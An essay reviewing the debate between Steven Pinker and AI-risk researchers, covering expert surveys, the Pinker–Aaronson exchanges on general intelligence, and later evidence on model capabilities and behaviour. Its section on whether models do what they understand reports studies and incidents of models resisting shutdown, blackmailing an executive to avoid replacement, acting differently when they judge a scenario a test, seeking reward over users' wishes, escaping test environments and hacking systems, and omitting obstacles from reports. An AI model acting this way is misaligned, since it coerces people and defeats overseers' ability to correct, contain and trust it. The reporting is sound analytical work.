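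The list includes Rodney Brooks, a genuine sceptic, but also Stuart Russell. Torres (2019), in *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*, compared Russell's inclusion to calling Darwin a creationist, and asked Russell about it. Russell replied that he had seen the passage and agreed it was "an incorrect characterization".

Besides naming Russell, Pinker quoted his remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" because they just call it building bridges. Pinker took this to support the view that AI is like any other technology, but Russell was describing how AI research ought to work. He thought the field had defined success as making machines good at reaching objectives, without making it part of the job to ensure that the objectives were right.

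In his reply to Torres, Pinker defended the listing by pointing out that Russell had written "there are reasons for optimism" in the article at issue and had given five ways of managing the risks. Pinker thought these showed that the fears were ill-conceived to begin with. He accused Russell of imagining an outlandish machine without safeguards and then announcing that we need safeguards.

Häggström (2019), in *Some notes on Pinker's response to Phil Torres*, found that Russell's answer to the 2015 Edge question treats existential risk from AI as a real concern throughout. Its reasons for optimism are things people could do about the risk. Häggström is right, because someone can think a risk can be reduced and still take it seriously. Pinker could have argued that these remedies made Russell's worries unnecessary, but that would have been Pinker's opinion, not Russell's.

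Some of Torres's other charges were weaker. Pinker had quoted Eric Zencey on the "seduction in apocalyptic thinking", which gives one's life historical meaning. Zencey told Torres that the quotation was "accurate but taken completely out of context", because people used it to suggest that he denied the danger of ecological collapse. Pinker answered that he had never attributed that view to Zencey. Zencey had written to Pinker that he did warn against the narcissistic appeal of such thinking, but that this "doesn't make it wrong". The quotation seems fair as a remark about psychology, though a reader would not have guessed that Zencey feared an ecological apocalypse. Pinker also mistakenly called Zencey, a political economist, an engineer.

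Torres similarly objected to Pinker's use of a line from Kai Bird's *New York Times* book review, which said that "any reasonable person" should conclude "humanity is screwed". Bird was writing about nuclear weapons and told Torres that he did not mean Armageddon was inevitable. Pinker replied that he had borrowed pithy words to introduce the subject of fatalism. He made a more substantial mistake when he said that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build AGI. Torres cited the risk researcher Seth Baum and a count of at least 45 such projects, including one at Harvard, Pinker's university.

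Pinker opened his reply by suggesting that Torres was attacking the book to protect a career built on warning about AI. Torres's motives have no bearing on whether Russell belonged on the list. But Torres's corrections do not refute Pinker's arguments about goals and intelligence.

In *Enlightenment Wars* (2019), Pinker cited more experts, including Brooks, who warned that people who imagine a technology far beyond today's can no longer see its limits, so their claims about it can't be proved false. Pinker also named Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among those who believed that deep learning needed new kinds of algorithm. That opinion concerns one method, and someone can hold it and still think that advanced AI would be dangerous. In May 2023, Hinton signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics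 and nuclear war.

### What the surveys found

Alexander had listed researchers who took AI risk seriously in *AI Researchers on AI Risk* (2015). They included Russell, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He also wrote that the two camps differed little in practice. They largely agreed that a few bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research, but the sceptics stressed the second point and the believers the first.

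Lists like Pinker's and Alexander's can show that an opinion is respectable, but a survey is needed to show how common it is. Grace (2017) pointed out in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that such lists can't show this, because nobody knows how many other researchers there are or whose views get into print.

Pinker was probably referring to the survey in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2025), which dates from 2012 and 2013 and first appeared in print in 2016. His book uses the phrase "an existential catastrophe", and the survey's worst outcome was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Müller and Bostrom asked four groups to suppose that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The most-cited AI researchers gave the worst outcome 8% on average, while people at AGI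 conferences gave it 24%, so the estimate depends heavily on which experts are asked.

The 8% is the average probability that these researchers gave to catastrophe, not the share of them who feared one, and it comes from only 29 people.

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, later put a similar question to much larger samples of researchers who had published papers at leading AI conferences. They asked how likely it was that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

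| Survey | Answers | Response rate | Probability of the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, the 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 | 29% | 8% (mean) |
| 2016, authors at two conferences | about 350 | 21% | 5% (median) |
| 2022, authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% | 5% (median) |
| 2023, authors at six conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% | 5% (median) |

A median of 5% means that at least half of respondents put the chance at 5% or higher. The 2016 result was available before Pinker wrote that most AI researchers dismiss the threat, and it is hard to reconcile with that claim. But it does not show that researchers expect disaster. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of the worst outcome at zero, and in 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

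Most people who received these surveys did not answer, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey. Even if all the dropouts had been the least worried people, the median would still have been 5%. This does not account for the roughly 85% who never started the survey.

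Critics have also attacked the survey's questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it. He complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them.

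There is some evidence that the survey estimates are unreliable. In 2023 one group gave a median of 5% for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group gave 10% for the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, even though one cause of an outcome cannot be more likely than all its causes combined. Pinker objected to such figures in general, writing in his newspaper essay that a small probability for an event without precedent is just a readout of somebody's subjective confidence. If that objection rules out these surveys, it also rules out the one he relied on.

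Researchers can give extinction a 5% chance without worrying much about it. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% named existential risk. This fits Pinker's original wording quite well, since most researchers evidently lose more sleep over other things. But the question covered only their greatest worry, so a researcher who named misinformation might still have put the chance of extinction at 5%.

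More researchers support safety research than either result suggests. In 2016, 48% wanted society to give it a higher priority and about 12% wanted a lower one. By 2023, 70% wanted a higher priority. The definition covered any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, including making systems easier to understand, so someone could support it without thinking about extinction. Researchers in the 2016 survey also considered Russell's argument about badly chosen objectives. About 70% agreed that this was at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought it was less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI.

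## Evidence from AI systems: general intelligence and how models behave

By 2022 the two sides had a real system to argue about. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to continue a piece of text, wrote fluent essays but also made silly mistakes. In June, Aaronson published Pinker's essay on what this meant on his blog, with a reply and Pinker's answer.

### June 2022: gadgets and a faster Einstein

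Pinker did not think GPT-3 worked like a human mind. It needed half a trillion words of training, which he put at about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children get pretty good at language after three years. But he pointed out that a machine can match or exceed a natural system while working differently, as aeroplanes do. He therefore treated whether larger models would lead to AGI as a separate question, one he thought ill-conceived because he considered "general intelligence" meaningless.

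Pinker proposed defining intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". Whether a basketball strategy is intelligent depends on whether the team is trying to win or lose, and can also depend on whether it is playing under professional or college rules. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that there will be no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets".

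Andrew Gauthier, a reader of the blog, objected that Pinker had confused a strategy with the system that produces it. A good coach can read either rulebook and work out how to play. Pinker had also written that no logician had outlined a normative model of general intelligence, but Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published one in 2007. They scored an agent by its average performance across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. Suppose there are only four environments, weighted equally. A specialist that scores 9 in one and 1 in each of the others averages 3, while an agent that scores 5 in all of them averages 5 and is more intelligent by this measure.

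Nobody can compute the Legg–Hutter score for a real machine, and the score depends on how much weight each environment gets. If every conceivable environment counted equally, including perverse ones, roughly speaking no agent would beat any other. So Pinker was right that intelligence is always relative to some set of problems, but that set can be very broad. In the same comments, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, suggested a system that could be an above-average worker in 80% of professions.

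Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence and instead gave the example of a computer that simulates Albert Einstein's brain a thousand times faster, so that a year of thought takes just under nine hours. Given the physics of 1904, he said, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If simulations of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself were added, with thousands of copies of each, they would soon dominate the world's intellectual life. Aaronson did not expect anyone to build AI this way. He wanted to show that something would clearly count as superintelligence, so whether people can build it is an engineering question.

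Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein's political ideas included a world government, and Pinker argued that a computer that gave such advice in seconds would not be superintelligent. He also argued that speed is of little use when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theory is a string of yes-or-no choices and that a scientist can check every theory of up to 40 choices in a year. Each further choice doubles the number of theories, so a thousandfold speed-up, or about ten doublings, extends the search only to 50 choices. If the true theory has 100, the search will still take about a million billion years.

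He also repeated his 2018 point that experiments can go only as fast as events in the world allow. If a medical researcher spends two years of a ten-year project thinking and eight waiting for trials, thinking a thousand times faster shortens the project to about eight years. A theorist's ten-year project with nine years of thinking would shrink to about one year.

Aaronson answered the point about search by arguing that Einstein didn't check theories one by one, and that a simulation of him would have the same shortcuts. The thousandfold speed-up would then apply to his way of thinking, shortcuts included. This seems right, and it leaves Pinker with the argument about experiments, which Aaronson had partly granted when he wrote that the simulated Einstein would have to wait an excruciatingly long time for results.

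*Einstein-Years*, a blog post by the physicist 4gravitons, raised a different difficulty. The real Einstein spent decades on a unified theory without useful progress, because his background and interests no longer suited the open problems. A thousand more years of Einstein might also produce nothing useful. But the post accepted Aaronson's conclusion if the computer simulates a whole population of scientists, since a century of physicists found what Einstein could not.

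### July 2022: IQ and superpowers

Aaronson's friend Sarah Constantin then asked whether Pinker's position was inconsistent with his long-standing defense of IQ research, which finds that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor *g*. If *g* measures something real in humans, she asked, why couldn't a machine have much more of it?

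In the second exchange on Aaronson's blog, Pinker answered that *g* describes differences among people and does not explain how thinking works. He noted that cars with better engines also tend to have better sound systems, but nobody learns how an engine works from a car's overall rating, or designs a "supervehicle" by extrapolating that rating. He also compared superintelligence to the word "superpower". Anyone can define a superpower as flight, X-ray vision and great strength, and would recognise Superman if they met him. Pinker's point was that machines do fly and see X-rays, but each uses its own technology, and steroids do not "scale" into superpowers.

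Aaronson replied that this was a different claim from the one he thought Pinker had been making. He called a concept coherent if we could recognise an example of it. A perpetual motion machine is coherent but physically impossible, whereas a square circle is incoherent. If superintelligence is like the perpetual motion machine, Pinker needed to explain why physics forbids it, and Aaronson could see no reason why it would. The width of the birth canal and the body's energy supply limited the human brain, and evolution did not shape it for algebraic number theory.

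Pinker clarified that he meant the word "corresponds to no single actual phenomenon in the world". Aaronson answered that the same was true of "computer" in the nineteenth century. A sceptic of that time could have asked why one device should play music, keep a calendar and do difficult sums, and would have been right that building it was difficult but wrong to doubt that it could exist. By the end of the exchange, Pinker's best points were about cost, difficulty and demand. Those are good reasons to expect slow progress, and later events can test them.

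### Pinker's forecasts and the record

In 2018 Pinker said he knew of nobody who was trying to build AGI, but people were already trying to. In June 2022 he said that "no one is using GPT-3" to write an article or legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. This was already doubtful, since start-ups such as Jasper had been selling marketing copy written with GPT-3 since 2021. It was soon badly out of date, as OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and in 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. The invented cases also illustrate why Pinker was doubtful, which was that he thought a text predictor has no reliable model of the world.

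Pinker also doubted that each larger model would avoid the previous one's blunders. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, recalls that GPT-3 could not say how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and adds another, but GPT-4 could. Alexander also quotes Pinker's 2023 comment on ChatGPT, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

Pinker doubted language models' progress, and on the mostly software tasks that METR measures, he was wrong. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure covers only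 tasks with checkable answers, so it does not measure all intellectual work.

It is harder to say who was right about driving. In July 2022 Pinker wrote that AI better than human drivers appeared to be "years if not decades away". Aaronson thought Waymo's cars were already near human safety, at least as taxis in a well-mapped city. Waymo has since analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, *Fortune*, November 2026). So in the places where the cars operate, the wait was years rather than decades. *Fortune* also reports that California barred the cars from freeways that month, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Pinker had said that rare situations of this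 sort make driving harder than it looks.

Aaronson had named his own test, expecting that by 2030 people would know whether language models could produce original mathematical proofs. Models can now do this. An internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Alexander mentions another internal model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

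The mathematics also bears on Pinker's claim that discovery depends more on the quality of the search than on its speed. AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, and the mathematician Terence Tao remarked in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Pinker's claim still looks true, but machines can now do some of the high-quality searching.

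In 2018 Musk accused Pinker of confusing narrow AI with general AI. Waymo's success fits Pinker's view, because it came from years of engineering aimed at one task. He drew the same lesson in late 2023, when he told the physicist David Deutsch on Joseph Walker's podcast that hoping ChatGPT would eventually drive was the wrong approach (Walker, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*). General-purpose models have since made some progress on physical tasks. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks.

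A model that helps with famous theorems but fails at four in ten robot tasks has uneven abilities, as Pinker would expect. Alexander replies that abilities still rise together, since the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in each. He also cites studies that found a general factor like *g* in primates and other animals. Pinker's comparison with cars still applies, because a newer model usually has more data and computation behind all its abilities, so the correlation need not come from a single mechanism. This may not matter much for the argument about risk, because a system that can do many kinds of work is general enough to be dangerous whether it relies on one mechanism or many.

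Pinker's point about experiments has held up better. The most impressive AI results of 2026 are in mathematics, where proofs don't require experiments, and these results don't show that drug trials can run any faster.

### Do models do what they understand?

A machine's capability does not determine whether it will pursue the wrong goal. Pinker predicted that machines would have the goals people give them, and that a clever machine would understand what people meant. Researchers can now look for exceptions to these predictions.

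In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (July 2025), Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, Palisade warned each model that the computer would shut down if it asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when it was told to allow itself to be shut down.

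This resembles Russell's robot that disables its off switch to fetch the coffee. But o3 had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown, and it may have misjudged which mattered more. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025). When they explicitly told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the resistance disappeared. Pinker and LeCun could fairly say that a designer fixed the fault with one sentence. The result does not count against Russell, though, since his robot also resists only to finish its job. Palisade later found that some newer models still interfered despite explicit instructions, in one condition up to 97% of the time.

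In *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues 2025), Anthropic tested sixteen models from several companies as email assistants at a fictional firm. In one version, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and several competitors' models did so in about 80%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. Direct instructions against such behavior reduced the rate of blackmail but did not eliminate it.

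One objection is that the researchers built a scenario with an opportunity for blackmail and few other ways out, and they said they knew of no such case in actual use. But in a version where they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was a test. Artificial scenarios may therefore sometimes make a model look better than it is. These rates are still little evidence of how often a model would meet such a situation at work.

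Both experiments looked at what models did in a single situation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked at how training affects a model's aims. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. Normally the grader rewards what users and developers want, so a model that aims to help people behaves like one that aims for a high score. To tell them apart, the researchers took versions of o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what they had been taught the grader rewarded.

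Nobody at OpenAI intended to build a model that cares about its grader. If the finding that training produced one holds generally, it weakens Pinker's claim that a designed machine has only the goals people give it, because training can reward a goal that its designers never chose. The evidence is limited because the versions tested came from one run without safety training, and the researchers had planted the beliefs that the test relied on. Wanting to please a grader is also very different from wanting to take over the world.

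Some of the evidence comes from real incidents rather than staged scenarios, such as an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal in September 2026. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, argues that the breach shows the real danger from AI is mundane, and that the laboratories' fixation on a "machine god" makes it worse. Reuters (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases in which agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Korman is right that such breaches call for ordinary security. They are also a problem for Pinker's expectation that people will keep AI as a tool with limited reach, because these systems acted outside the limits their makers had set.

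Models that understand instructions well usually follow them, which supports Pinker's view. The genie that takes every wish literally is a poor description of current AI. But the blackmail runs showed that understanding is not enough to ensure good behaviour, and a better model can still be worse in some respects. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than the previous one, but in two tests more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, that had blocked their work. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. Engineers are correcting faults, as Pinker said they would, but the faults occur in models that understood the task.

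### Pinker's views since 2022

Pinker has changed his mind about what neural networks can do. In the first exchange with Aaronson, he admitted that they had refuted his intuitions. He went a little further in September 2025, saying in Conversations with Tyler's *Steven Pinker on Coordination, Common Knowledge, and the Retreat of Liberal Enlightenment* (2025) that the models could do more than he would have guessed from how they are built, and that his intuitions might be useless at such a scale. He still suspected that they work very differently from brains, because they need the equivalent of 30,000 years of speech and still make things up.

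A few weeks later he told *The Times* that this tendency is "built into the architecture" of language models, and that this made him sceptical of the wilder predictions about white-collar work. The job figures so far are consistent with his scepticism. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (*Fortune*, December 2026) reports 208,000 layoffs that US companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, a small number for the US economy. His description of the output as "third rate, barely passable" has proved less accurate, at least for mathematics and code.

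Pinker has hardly changed his view of existential risk. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he calls the whole discussion "unmoored" from biology, psychology and real AI. Talking to Deutsch later that year, he repeated his arguments about gadgets and experiments and called the paper-clip scenario "preposterous". He was less sure about malevolent people. When Walker asked about the worst or most incompetent developers, Pinker himself brought up the possibility that someone might use AI to engineer a virus, and said we do not know whether the defenders would win. That is more cautious than his 2015 remark that a malevolent person who wanted an army of robots would need a very improbable run of luck.

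In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that debates reward clever lines over truth, and repeated that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous. In November he published a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), criticizing *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of the forecast's endings, an AI pretends to be safe, brings general prosperity and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI extinguishing humanity at between one in five and one in three.

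In Robbins's satirical review of the quarrel, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points". Robbins also reports that Pinker and Alexander both want AI regulated, not banned. In Robbins's account, Pinker thinks AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people make offers some protection, but Alexander expects people to hand over that control.
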